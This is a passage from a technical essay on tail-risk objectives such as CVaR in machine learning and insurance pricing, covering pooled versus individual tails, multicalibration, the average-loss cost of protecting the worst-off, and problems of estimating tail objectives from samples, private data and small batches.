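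The problem is less severe when the classes give similar rates. If every sensible class gave Maria a rate between 6% and 8%, the choice of class would hardly affect her premium. Where the rates differ widely, an insurer could report the range, much as Walley's theory gives upper and lower prices.

### What the pooled distribution hides

When a risk measure pools people's losses, it discards information about how the risk is divided among them, as two arrangements show. Under the lottery, each person has an independent 10% chance of losing 10 and otherwise loses nothing. Under the fixed list, one known person in ten is certain to lose 10 and the others to lose nothing.

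A person drawn at random has a 10% chance of losing 10 under both. The pooled distributions are therefore identical, and every law-invariant measure must score them equally:

| Measure | Lottery | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| MaxVar | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Individuals face very different prospects in the two cases. Suppose the model also gives everyone a benefit worth 2. Under the lottery, each person can expect to gain 1 and so has a reason to accept the model. Under the fixed list, nine people gain 2 and the tenth is certain to lose 8. The variance is 9 in both cases, but it comes entirely from luck in the lottery and entirely from differences between people in the fixed list. A shared premium of 1 would be chance solidarity in the lottery and risk solidarity in the fixed list.

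If the same arrangement repeats each year, and a developer adds up each person's losses over ten years, the worst-off tenth lose about 28 each under the lottery and 100 each under the fixed list. So a law-invariant measure can tell the two apart if it is applied to each person's total instead of separate yearly losses. This requires records that follow people over time.

This example is a problem for the sceptic because it relies on people having individual prospects, and under the strong form of the reference-class argument they have none. Both arguments can hold only if "prospect" means the risk given some stated information. Whether an arrangement is a lottery or a fixed list then depends on what that information includes. If everyone who loses 10 turns out to live on the same street, what looked like a lottery was a fixed list. Fröhlich and Williamson accept something close to this, suggesting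 that treating an accident as random is partly a moral decision to say that it could have happened to any of us.

### The pooled tail and each person's own tail

A lemma in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, from 2026, proves that the pooled tail is never smaller than the average of the individual cases' own tails, which were 4 and 3.5 in the earlier two-person example. Write x for what the developer knows about a case:

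$$E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L\mid x)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)$$

The proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For any threshold t, each case satisfies

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L\mid x) \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{\tau}E\big[(L-t)_+\mid x\big]$$

because the left side is the minimum of the right side over all thresholds. Averaging over cases turns the right side into the same expression for the pooled losses. This holds for every t, including the one that gives the pooled CVaR. The two sides are equal when every case has the same distribution of losses.

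At τ = 0.1, the pooled CVaR and the average of the individual CVaRs are both 10 under the lottery, because the worst tenth of outcomes is a loss of 10 for each person and for the pool. Under the fixed list, the pooled CVaR is still 10, but nine people have a CVaR of 0 and one has a CVaR of 10, so the average is 1. The two differ because the pooled measure uses one threshold, t, for everybody. With t = 10, the formula assigns 10 to each of the nine people who can't lose anything.

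A low pooled CVaR doesn't protect every individual. If one person in a hundred is certain to lose 10 and nobody else loses anything, the pooled CVaR at τ = 0.1 is 1, but that person's own CVaR is 10.

It might seem that a developer should measure each person's own tail instead. The order of the steps matters a great deal, however:

| Method, with τ = 0.1 | Lottery | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the pooled losses | 10 | 10 |
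| CVaR for each person, then the average across people | 10 | 1 |
| Average for each person, then CVaR across people | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR for each person, then CVaR across people | 10 | 10 |

Averaging people's own tails makes the fixed list look ten times better than the lottery, because it penalizes uncertainty and ignores who bears the loss. A developer who wants to avoid singling people out should instead apply CVaR across people's expected losses. Li and colleagues take this approach with attributes such as age and race.

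Either way, the developer has to estimate something about each person separately. The same 2026 paper gives the example of an ambulance dispatcher who chooses a route each morning and sees only that morning's travel times. With one outcome per case, estimating the case's own tail requires a model of the outcomes that didn't happen. Such models exist, but using them means solving a harder optimisation problem for every decision. If no recorded feature predicts who will lose, nobody can tell the lottery from the fixed list using a single year of data.

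### Calibration across groups

If a developer cannot determine individual risks, they can at least check forecasts on groups. A premium is calibrated if the people who pay it cost that much on average. All three premium schemes for the 100 drivers are calibrated. For example, the drivers who pay 300 cost 300 on average. The schemes differ on smaller groups. The equal premium of 200 is too low for city drivers, who cost 300 on average, and the area-based premium of 300 is too low for fast city drivers, who cost 700. Fröhlich and Williamson describe a spectrum from one group containing everybody, which is full solidarity, to groups of one.

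Baumann and Loi see group calibration as the right response to the reference-class problem. They argue that a private insurer should make sure that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever social group they belong to. An auditor can test this, unlike perfect actuarial fairness. They reject equal average premiums for every group because that would ignore real differences in risk. An insurer that charged everybody the same would also lose its low-risk customers, unless the state compelled them to stay, as many states do for health insurance. Their argument assumes that private insurance owes people only chance solidarity, so it won't persuade someone who thinks insurers owe more.

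Multicalibration, which computer scientists proposed in 2018, extends the test to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Maria would count towards the checks for 24-year-olds, for women and for her town. Within each group, errors must cancel out among people with the same forecast, but Maria's forecast needn't equal the rate in any of the groups. The developer therefore doesn't have to pick one correct reference class.

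Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, tested multicalibration on 677,991 French motor insurance policies. Their model predicted how often each driver would claim. They sorted the drivers into ten premium bands and three groups by car age, and measured the gap between predicted and actual claims in each of the 30 cells. They then adjusted the predictions to close a fifth of the gap, and repeated this until the corrections were small. In cells with few drivers, they drew the correction towards the average for the whole band to reduce the influence of chance.

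| Premium | Prediction error (deviance) | Ranking of drivers (Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Calibrated overall | 33,883 | 0.724 |
| Calibrated within car-age groups | 33,780 | 0.688 |

A lower deviance and a higher Gini coefficient are better. Denuit and colleagues stress that group calibration improved accuracy, whereas fairness requirements usually reduce it. But 96% of the reduction in error came from calibrating the model overall. Adding the groups reduced the error by a further 0.3% and made the model worse at ranking drivers from low to high risk. The test was also mild, because the three groups don't overlap and a car's age is hardly a sensitive feature.

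They also prove that group calibration generally conflicts with a ban on using the feature that defines the groups. Suppose that, among people who would pay the same unisex premium of 10, men cost the insurer 12 on average and women cost 8. The premium is too low for men and too high for women, and the insurer can correct it only by charging them different amounts. Insurers in the European Union can't do that under the Test-Achats ruling, so they can't pass Baumann and Loi's test in such a case.

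Finer groups also need more data, as they do when a developer compares error rates. Fröhlich and Williamson cite the statistician Philip Dawid for the point that multicalibration is still not individual, however fine its groups. Multicalibration would detect the fixed list if the people on it shared a recorded feature, but not otherwise.

### Why policies still use aggregates

The strongest reply to sceptics of aggregates is that somebody has to choose a rule before knowing whom it will hurt. A hospital that refused to use aggregates couldn't decide between two diagnostic models. Its doctors would have to rely on their own judgement, which also comes from experience with earlier patients. Fröhlich and Williamson leave open how far human decision-makers can treat anybody purely as an individual.

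*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* defends the pooled tail on these grounds, as the right measure for a decision-maker who faces a stream of cases. This is convincing for a dispatcher responsible for every ambulance, but each patient is in only one. The long-run argument for the average has the same weakness. Fröhlich and Williamson report a similar objection from the insurance scholars Sylvestre Frezal and Laurence Barry, that the expected value suits an insurer considering the whole pool but isn't necessarily fair to the policyholder.

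An aggregate can therefore justify choosing a policy without showing that the policy is good for a particular person. Fröhlich and Williamson draw on earlier work to suggest treating a reference class as a class of solidarity, so that choosing the class means deciding who should share whose losses. On this view, an insurer who groups Maria with other 24-year-olds has to defend that grouping on moral as well as statistical grounds.

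Insurance can redistribute a loss after it happens, which most machine-learning systems can't do. If everyone pays 1 into a pool that compensates whoever loses 10, each person under the fixed list ends up with a loss of 1, including the one who was certain to lose. A lender could similarly compensate applicants whom its model wrongly rejected, if it could identify them. A hospital could pay a patient whose cancer its model missed, but the other patients can't take on a share of the illness.

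## What protecting the worst-off costs on average

Choosing model B over model A cuts person 10's loss from 10 to 4 but raises the ten people's average loss from 2.0 to 2.4. How much a tail objective raises the average loss depends on the models available to the developer, but the increase has an upper limit that applies to any set of models.

### The largest possible cost

If losses are never negative, every model satisfies

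$$E[L] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}E[L]$$

The left side holds because the average loss over the worst cases can't be lower than the average over all cases. The right side holds because the extra weight on any case is capped at 1/τ, a limit that *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* calls the density envelope.

Write "avg" for the model with the lowest average loss and "tail" for the model with the lowest CVaR. Then

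$$E[L_{\text{tail}}] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L_{\text{tail}}) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L_{\text{avg}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}E[L_{\text{avg}}]$$

The middle step holds because no model has a lower CVaR than the tail model. So a developer who minimises CVaR at τ = 0.2 ends up with at most five times the lowest possible average loss. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that the model with the best average has a CVaR at most 1/τ times the lowest possible:

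$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L_{\text{avg}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}E[L_{\text{avg}}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}E[L_{\text{tail}}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L_{\text{tail}})$$

In the ten-person example, B's average is 1.2 times A's, and A's CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 1.7 times B's. Both ratios are far below five, but other cases come close. Suppose one model gives a fifth of the people a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, so its average is 0.2 and its CVaR is 1. If a rival gives everybody a loss of 0.99, its CVaR is slightly lower, so minimizing CVaR selects the rival, although its average is almost five times as high. If the rival gives everybody a loss of 0.21 instead, minimizing the average selects the first model, although its CVaR is almost five times the rival's.

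The chain of inequalities also shows that the tail model's average loss can't exceed the ordinary model's CVaR. This limit is more useful in practice because a developer can measure that CVaR before trying a tail objective. If the ordinary model has an average loss of 2.0 and a CVaR of 2.2, switching to a tail objective can raise the average by at most 0.2. It can also lower the CVaR by at most 0.2, since no model has an average below 2.0 and CVaR is never below the average. For model A, the gap is 4, so the average could rise by up to 4 and the CVaR could fall by up to 4.

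A percentage increase in average loss is only meaningful if a loss of zero means no harm. In the example, subtracting 1 from every loss doesn't change how any coherent measure ranks A and B, but it makes B's average 40% higher than A's instead of 20%.

### Mixing the two aims

A developer who finds CVaR too strict can minimise a mixture:

$$\beta\,E[L] + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

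At τ = 0.2, this is 6 − 4β for model A and 3.5 − 1.1β for model B:

| β (weight on the average) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The choice switches from B to A when β, the weight on the average, rises above 25/29, or about 0.86.

This is less strange than it looks, because β doesn't directly measure how much the worst-off count. A unit of loss inside the worst share τ counts

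$$1 + \frac{1-\beta}{\beta\tau}$$

times as much as a unit outside it, which is 1.8 at the switching point. Moving from A to B lowers the combined loss of the two worst-off people by 5 units and raises everyone else's by 9, and 9/5 is 1.8. Anyone who thinks that a unit of loss in the worst fifth matters more than 1.8 times as much as a unit elsewhere should choose B. People can argue about that exchange rate more easily than about β.

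Mixing also lowers the limit on how much the average loss can rise. The mixture always lies between the average and β + (1 − β)/τ times the average, so the model that minimises it has an average loss at most that many times the lowest possible. At τ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the limit is 1.8 times the lowest possible average loss, compared with 5 times without mixing.

Some compromises do not minimise the mixture for any β. Suppose the developer also has model J, with losses of 5, 4, six 2s and two 1s. Its average of 2.3 and its CVaR of 4.5 at τ = 0.2 both lie between those of A and B, but for every β, either A or B has a lower mixture. A developer who wants J has to set a limit instead, for example by minimising the average among models with a CVaR of at most 5.

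*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes measurements of how the price of such a limit rises as it tightens. The task involves financial risk, and a negative average loss is a gain:

| Limit on CVaR | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −35.6 | −21.5 | −9.0 |
| 5 | −21.3 | −10.7 | −4.5 |
| 2 | −8.6 | −4.3 | −1.8 |

Tightening the limit from 5 to 2 removes about 60% of the average gain in every column, as one would expect if the system simply made smaller bets. Moving from the table's mildest limit to its strictest removes 95% of the gain. These are averages over repeated runs that varied a good deal, with a spread of 6.3 around −35.6.

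### Four experiments with small models

Fröhlich and Williamson tested tail objectives on four tasks. They compared the ordinary average with CVaR at τ = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and with mixtures of the average and CVaR at τ = 0.3, with β = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

Two of the tasks were compression. In one, a linear model reduced each image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to 50 numbers and then rebuilt it, and the loss was the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The model was trained on 6,000 images and tested on 54,000 others. The other task used US census records, with 10,000 people for training, 38,842 for testing and five numbers per person. The objective used individual losses. Fröhlich and Williamson repeated each task 25 times with different random splits of the data.

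The tail objectives lowered tail losses. With moderate settings the average loss hardly changed, but at τ = 0.2 it clearly rose. Training on the ordinary average produced the most unequal losses, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all cases have the same loss and 1 if one case has all the loss.

For the third task, they trained a classifier with a single linear layer to recognise digits, and applied the risk measure to the average losses of the ten digits. They made the training data unbalanced, with 5,000 examples of the most common digit and 826 of the rarest. The test data had roughly equal numbers of each. They did 50 runs, shuffling which digits were common and which were rare. The tail objectives reduced the inequality between digits and raised the average accuracy across them. The gain in accuracy was small, since the graph of the results runs only from 88.5% to 90.5%.

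The average improved because the digits appeared in different proportions in the training and test data, which made the training average the wrong target. The rarest digit made up 3.5% of the training data and 10% of the test data, so its weight had to rise by a factor of 2.9 to match. CVaR allows that much reweighting when τ is 0.35 or below. A developer who knew the test proportions could have reweighted the digits directly, without a risk measure.

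The last task was to predict the rating of a wine, on a scale from 3 to 9, from 11 chemical measurements. Fröhlich and Williamson trained a network with 24 hidden units on equal numbers of red and white wines (1,279 each), but over 50 runs the errors were still larger for white wines. The tail objectives narrowed the gap between the two colours and slightly raised the mean of the two error rates. That mean counts red and white equally, although 92% of the wines in the test were white. If the error on white wines fell, the average error per bottle may well have fallen too.

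These results fit those of Williamson and Menon, whose predictions got worse as τ fell. They suggest that a moderate tail weight did little harm to average performance in these experiments. But the models were tiny and the results appear only as graphs, so they don't give a figure that a developer could use elsewhere.

### Robots and safety budgets

More recent measurements come from larger or very different systems, especially reinforcement learning, where greater safety means less reward. *BCPPO* (2026), which introduces a training method of that name, covers 175 training runs on simulated safety tasks. In 18 of them, the trained program met its budget for the average safety cost but exceeded it in the tail. Most combinations of method and task showed no such pattern. On two walking tasks, rival methods often earned more reward than BCPPO but had higher tail costs. BCPPO did better on both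 reward and tail cost, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, in only three comparisons.

Tetteh and Fleming compared a controller called OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest safety costs it predicts, with two standard methods that constrain the average cost. The budget was 25 per run, and each figure for tail cost is the average over the worst tenth of 100 test runs:

| Task | Method | Reward | Tail cost |
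|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | OQ-SAC | 2,877 | 1 |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,164 | 97 |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | 517 | 18 |
| PointGoal2 | OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 358 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointGoal2 | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 297 |

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, OQ-SAC earned 9% to 12% less reward than two methods that exceeded the tail budget more than twentyfold. This comparison is rough because SAC-Lagrangian's reward varied enormously between its three training runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the method with the safest tail also earned the most reward. On PointGoal2, a navigation task with many hazards, every method earned almost no reward and far exceeded the budget.

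The tail penalty doesn't account for all of the good results. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the average predicted cost, the controller still kept its tail cost within the limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it got more reward than the version with the tail penalty.

They argue that the reward lost to safety differs between tasks because it depends on how often a run can be both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every test run on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of runs on Walker2d, another walking task, and typically earned high rewards in those runs. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of its runs combined safety with a high reward. On PointGoal2, the safe runs earned almost no reward. They also added hazards to a simpler navigation task. The reward stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82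 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the reward fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures mean little, but none of the settings was safe.

Training for the worst cases can also give worse results on those cases than ordinary average training. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, trained robot controllers on many variants of a task and measured the average reward on the worst tenth of variants. On a simulated moon landing, average training scored 185.5, while two existing robust methods, DRM and GDRM, scored 96.8 and 93.7. A new method, which uses a small neural network to predict on which variants the controller will do worst next, scored 265.8. Wen and colleagues describe its overall average reward as competitive with the alternatives.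 On one walking task, DRM took 34% more computing time than average training, and the new method took 8% more.

### Image generators and language models

Tail objectives have also reached generative models. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steered Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older image generator, while it produced pictures of cats. One scoring rule rewarded images that compress well and another rewarded attractive ones. Their tail-averse steering improved the average as well as the tail (higher is better):

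| Score | Steering | Average | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | None | −96.0 | −123.4 |
| Compression | For the average | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| Compression | For the tail | −67.1 | −78.4 |
| Attractiveness | None | 5.88 | 5.46 |
| Attractiveness | For the average | 5.92 | 5.52 |
| Attractiveness | For the tail | 5.93 | 5.53 |

A method that aims at the average should have the best average, so these figures need explaining. Both kinds of steering also penalise moving away from the original generator. If both minimised their objectives exactly, the tail version could beat the average version's score only by moving further away, since otherwise it would also have done better on the average version's own objective. Its images may therefore be less typical of the original generator, which the two scores don't measure. In practice the steering is approximate, so part of the gain may have another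 source. In tests on synthetic data, Liang and Yu found that the tail version had the better trade-off between the tail and typicality at several strengths of the penalty. They warn that a CVaR objective doesn't guarantee a better average.

The usual worry with language models is that a heavy tail weight makes answers too cautious. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that a small τ suits medical or legal advice but can needlessly make casual conversation or creative writing less helpful or varied. They trained a single model that takes τ as an input. A small added network converts τ into a blend of adjustments to some of the model's parameters, so an operator can change τ without retraining. In tests on models with up to eight billion parameters, they report that this method roughly matched separate models trained for each τ and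 controlled the tail more reliably than stating τ in the prompt.

This would let an operator accept worse average performance only in uses where bad answers do real damage. However, the objective first measures the tail of each prompt's answers and then averages across prompts, the same order of steps that favoured the fixed list over the lottery. It therefore offers little protection to users whose prompts reliably get poor answers.

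### When the trade-off disappears

There is no trade-off when the same model is best both on average and in the tail. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* reports a controlled comparison of ordinary and tail-weighted training on a standard set of benchmark problems. The loss was regret, meaning how much worse a decision turned out than the best possible one. Average regret over the worst tenth of cases was the same for both methods, at 0.38 for finding the shortest route and 1.61 for packing valuable items into a limited space.

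A further experiment used data altered to create a conflict between the average and the tail. In the route problem, some roads cost a tenth of their normal amount 80% of the time and three times the normal amount otherwise. Such a road costs 0.68 of the normal amount on average, but its worst tenth averages 3. Ignoring other noise, avoiding it raises the average cost by 47% and cuts the tail cost by two-thirds. On these data, tail weighting cut the worst-tenth regret from 11.04 to 4.99 for routes and from 20.54 to 8.18 for packing. A simpler model, trained only to predict costs accurately, achieved 5.36 and 10.73. The results tables give only the tail, so the effect on average regret remains unknown.

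The trade-off also disappears when the model has enough spare capacity. If some available model has zero loss for everybody, the lowest average is zero, so by the 1/τ limit the model that the tail objective selects must also have an average loss of zero. On one of the benchmark problems, choosing an investment portfolio, every method had a worst-tenth regret of 0.00. Large neural networks can often fit all of their training data, and then the choice of aggregator hardly matters during training. It can still matter for new cases, where the losses aren't zero.

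Finally, the average can change after training. Suppose people like person 10 make up a share q of the model's users, up from 10% in the original population, and the other nine keep their relative proportions. Model A's average is then 1.11(1 − q) + 10q and model B's is 2.22(1 − q) + 4q, so B has the lower average once q exceeds about 16%. This happened with the unbalanced digits. If people like person 10 became rarer instead, B's average would exceed A's by more than expected.

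### Levelling down

Philosophers have long objected to equality as a goal because one can achieve it by levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods do this. A method that must equalise a rate between groups can raise it for the disadvantaged group, lower it for the advantaged group, or both, and in practice methods tend to do both. They object to cases where the advantaged group's loss does nothing to help the other group.

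Model G, from the comparison of group error rates, was wrong about 5% of a majority and 20% of a minority. A model K that is wrong about 20% of both groups satisfies a rule requiring equal error rates, although it helps nobody, while G breaks the rule. CVaR across groups at τ = 0.5 is lower for G (8%) than for K (20%), and because coherent measures are monotone, none of them can score K better than G.

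At τ = 0.1, though, only the minority counts, so K and G both score 20% and training could end at either. Any positive weight on the average breaks the tie. With β = 0.1, G scores 18.65% and K still scores 20%.

Minimising CVaR with a small tail, like minimising the maximum loss, can harm many people to help a few. Suppose one model gives ten people out of 1,000 a loss of 10 and the other 990 a loss of 1, while a second model gives the ten a loss of 9.9 and the others 9.8. CVaR at τ = 0.01 is 10 for the first model and 9.9 for the second, so minimising it selects the second. That choice reduces the ten people's total loss by 1 and increases the others' by 8,712. Few would defend it, although it isn't levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, since ten people gain.

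The mixed objective rejects the second model once β exceeds about 1.1%, but a weight that small still allows trades almost as extreme. Choosing the exchange rate R first and then setting β = 1/(1 + τ(R − 1)) is safer. For example, a developer who would accept at most ten units of extra loss elsewhere to save one unit in the worst 1% needs β = 0.92. For a given R, a smaller tail requires more weight on the average.

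Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Suppose a screening programme detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A rule that requires equal detection could leave both groups at 70%. A minimum of 80% requires better detection in the second group and gives no reason to lower it in the first. If the health service can screen only a fixed number of people, raising the second group's rate may still lower the first's, but the second group benefits from that loss.

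They accept that levelling down could sometimes be justified, for instance by the value of equality itself, but argue that the field rarely collects the evidence to show this. Even the wine experiment doesn't provide enough evidence, since a narrower gap with a higher mean error could mean that white wines did better or only that red wines did worse. White wines did better only if the gap narrowed by more than twice the rise in the mean. A developer can show which happened by publishing each group's loss before and after the change, instead of the mean and the gap.

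Minimum rates avoid needless harm, but they don't help when a standard can't be met. In Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison, no method met the tail budget on any of the four navigation tasks. If meeting such a limit were a condition for using the system, the remaining options would be to relax the limit, change the task or not use the system.

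## Whether a tail objective can be learned from data

The earlier comparisons assumed that a developer can find the model with the lowest CVaR. In practice, the developer has only a sample of the population, trains on a small batch of it at a time and can't be sure that every label is right. These problems hurt a tail objective more than an average.

### How many cases inform the tail

Suppose 0.5% of cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The CVaR at τ = 0.01 is then 0.5. A sample of 10,000 cases will contain 50 bad ones, give or take 7, so the estimated CVaR will be 0.5, give or take 0.07. Cutting that error to 0.007 takes a million cases.

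The general rule in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* is that, if losses lie between 0 and 1, the typical error from n cases is of the order of 1/√(nτ), about the same as for an ordinary average of nτ cases. No estimator does better on every population. The reason is easiest to see when a share 1 − τ of cases have a loss of 0 under every model. The CVaR is then the average loss of the remaining cases, and only about nτ of the cases in the sample carry information about it.

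Choosing a model takes more data than evaluating one, because some candidates will look good by luck. With M candidates, the error grows to about √(ln(2M)/(nτ)). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, that is 0.03 for the average loss and 0.28 for CVaR at τ = 0.01. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, had proved a weaker guarantee, with an error bound that grows as 1/τ instead of 1/√τ. In this example, their bound is uninformative because it is above 1, the largest possible loss.

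A measure that depends less on extreme losses needs less data to estimate. Kania bounds the estimation error using the fundamental function φ(t), which is the measure's value when a share t of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0. For losses between 0 and 1, an estimate from 10,000 cases is within φ(0.0136) of the true value with at least 95% confidence. This margin is 0.014 for the average, 0.027 for MaxVar and 0.068 for CVaR at τ = 0.2.

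No sample size guarantees an accurate estimate of the maximum loss for every population. Any method of estimating it will, for some populations, be wrong by almost half the range of losses nearly half the time. Kania proposes setting a minimum tail fraction, which replaces the maximum with a CVaR at a small τ. The developer can lower this minimum as data accumulate, but the estimate still won't be reliable for every population at once.

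### Losses without an upper limit

Many losses have no ceiling, and a few enormous ones can then dominate the sample. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* covers this case by assuming only that the average of $L^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The error of the model with the lowest sample CVaR is then of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

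leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the model. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

| λ | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finite variance) | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 0.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

Setting τ = 1 gives the rate for the ordinary average, so heavy tails slow down estimation of the average too. CVaR adds the factor 1/τ. Halving τ doubles the error, and bringing it back down takes 4, 8 or 32 times as much data, depending on how heavy the tails are. With bounded losses, twice as much would be enough.

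CVaR also depends on a threshold, the VaR, which the developer must estimate from the same data. If few losses lie near the threshold, a small change in the data can shift the estimate a lot. Suppose that a wrongful refusal has a loss of 10 and every other decision a loss of 0. At τ = 0.05, the VaR is 0 if the model wrongly refuses 4.9% of applicants and 10 if it wrongly refuses 5.1%. The CVaR only rises from 9.8 to 10. But the threshold determines which cases count in training, so an unstable threshold can make the chosen model unstable.

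The same 2026 paper constructs an extreme case with two models, where one has the lower CVaR in the population but changing a single observation can switch which one looks better in the sample. The chance of this is small and shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. The example is deliberately difficult, so it doesn't show how often real training runs are this fragile.

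### Private data

Some developers must also protect the privacy of the people in their data. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller ε is stricter. Algorithms achieve this by adding enough random noise to hide the effect of any single record.

Under CVaR, one record can have up to 1/τ times its ordinary weight. With losses between 0 and 1, changing it can move the sample CVaR by 1/(nτ), and the noise must be about 1/ε times as large as that. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* shows that this extra error is unavoidable. For 10,000 cases and ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors:

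| τ | Cases in the tail | Error from sampling | Extra error from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Private training adds almost no error for the average loss but doubles the error at τ = 0.01. This conflict is hard to avoid because the highest losses often come from unusual people, whose records privacy rules are meant to protect and a tail objective most depends on. For convex models with d parameters and n cases, εnτ must be well above √d for private training to achieve much. With 10,000 parameters, 10,000 cases, τ = 0.01 and ε = 1, εnτ and √d are both 100, so private training would achieve little.

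### Why small batches mislead

Even with plenty of data, training presents a further difficulty, because the algorithm sees only a small batch of cases at each step. An average survives this well, since the mean of the batch averages is the overall average. The CVaR doesn't. For the ten people, the mean CVaR at τ = 0.2 over all possible batches of a given size is:

| People per batch | Model A | Model B |
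|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 5.78 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 3.50 |

If each batch contains one person, the batch's CVaR is that person's loss, so the developer minimises the ordinary average loss and prefers model A. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022) point this out for spectral risk measures in general in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*.

A small batch understates the CVaR on average because the tail can only include people in the batch. If person 10 is absent, somebody with a lower loss takes their place. Small batches also make τ less meaningful, because the CVaR of a batch with at most 1/τ cases is its largest loss. A developer who uses batches of 64 will therefore get the same training run with τ = 0.01 as with τ = 0.001. In both cases, the objective is the expected largest loss among 64 random cases.

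In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), Levy, Carmon and colleagues proved that for a batch of m cases the understatement is at most of the order of 1/√(τm) times the range of the losses. This limit is not useful when τm is 1 or less. But in their experiments with linear models, on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the error from small batches became negligible at a batch size of 10. Their training was 9 to 36 times more efficient than computing the CVaR over the whole data set at every step. They also tried an unbiased estimator, but its results varied more from step to step and it did worse in practice.

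"Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization" (Levy et al., 2020) shows that, for convex losses, the number of gradient computations needed to minimize the average loss over the worst fraction τ of examples needn't depend on the number of examples or parameters. It does grow as 1/τ, and no method can avoid this in the worst case. Training on the worst 1% can therefore take roughly a hundred times as many computations as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

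Another option is to train on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which has no batch bias because it is an average over cases. But training on it is noisy, because cases below the formula's threshold contribute nothing and the effect of each case above it is multiplied by 1/τ. In a batch of 100 with τ = 0.01, on average one case is above the threshold, and its effect is multiplied by 100. In 37% of batches, no case is above the threshold. Curi and colleagues found that training this way usually caused numerical overflow at normal learning rates. At lower rates, a network trained this way on images never got above 70% accuracy on its training data.

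### Sampling hard cases more often

Curi and colleagues avoid the noise by changing which cases the algorithm sees. Their method is a game between a learner, which lowers the loss, and a sampler, which looks for cases where the loss is high:

1. The sampler starts by giving every case the same probability.
2. It draws a case, and the learner takes an ordinary training step on it.
3. The sampler raises the probability of that case, by more if the loss was high.
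4. A cap keeps every probability at or below 1/(τN), where N is the number of cases, and the process repeats.

This is the same cap as in the reweighting form of CVaR. Because hard cases come up more often, the learner doesn't need to multiply their effect by 1/τ.

In tests on three standard image collections, the method matched the accuracy of average training and had a lower CVaR. It reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for average training and 21 for a smoothed version of the threshold formula. On small classification tasks at τ = 0.01, the threshold formula achieved a lower CVaR than the new method by giving every class nearly the same probability. This made its predictions poor, so a low CVaR isn't enough to show that training worked.

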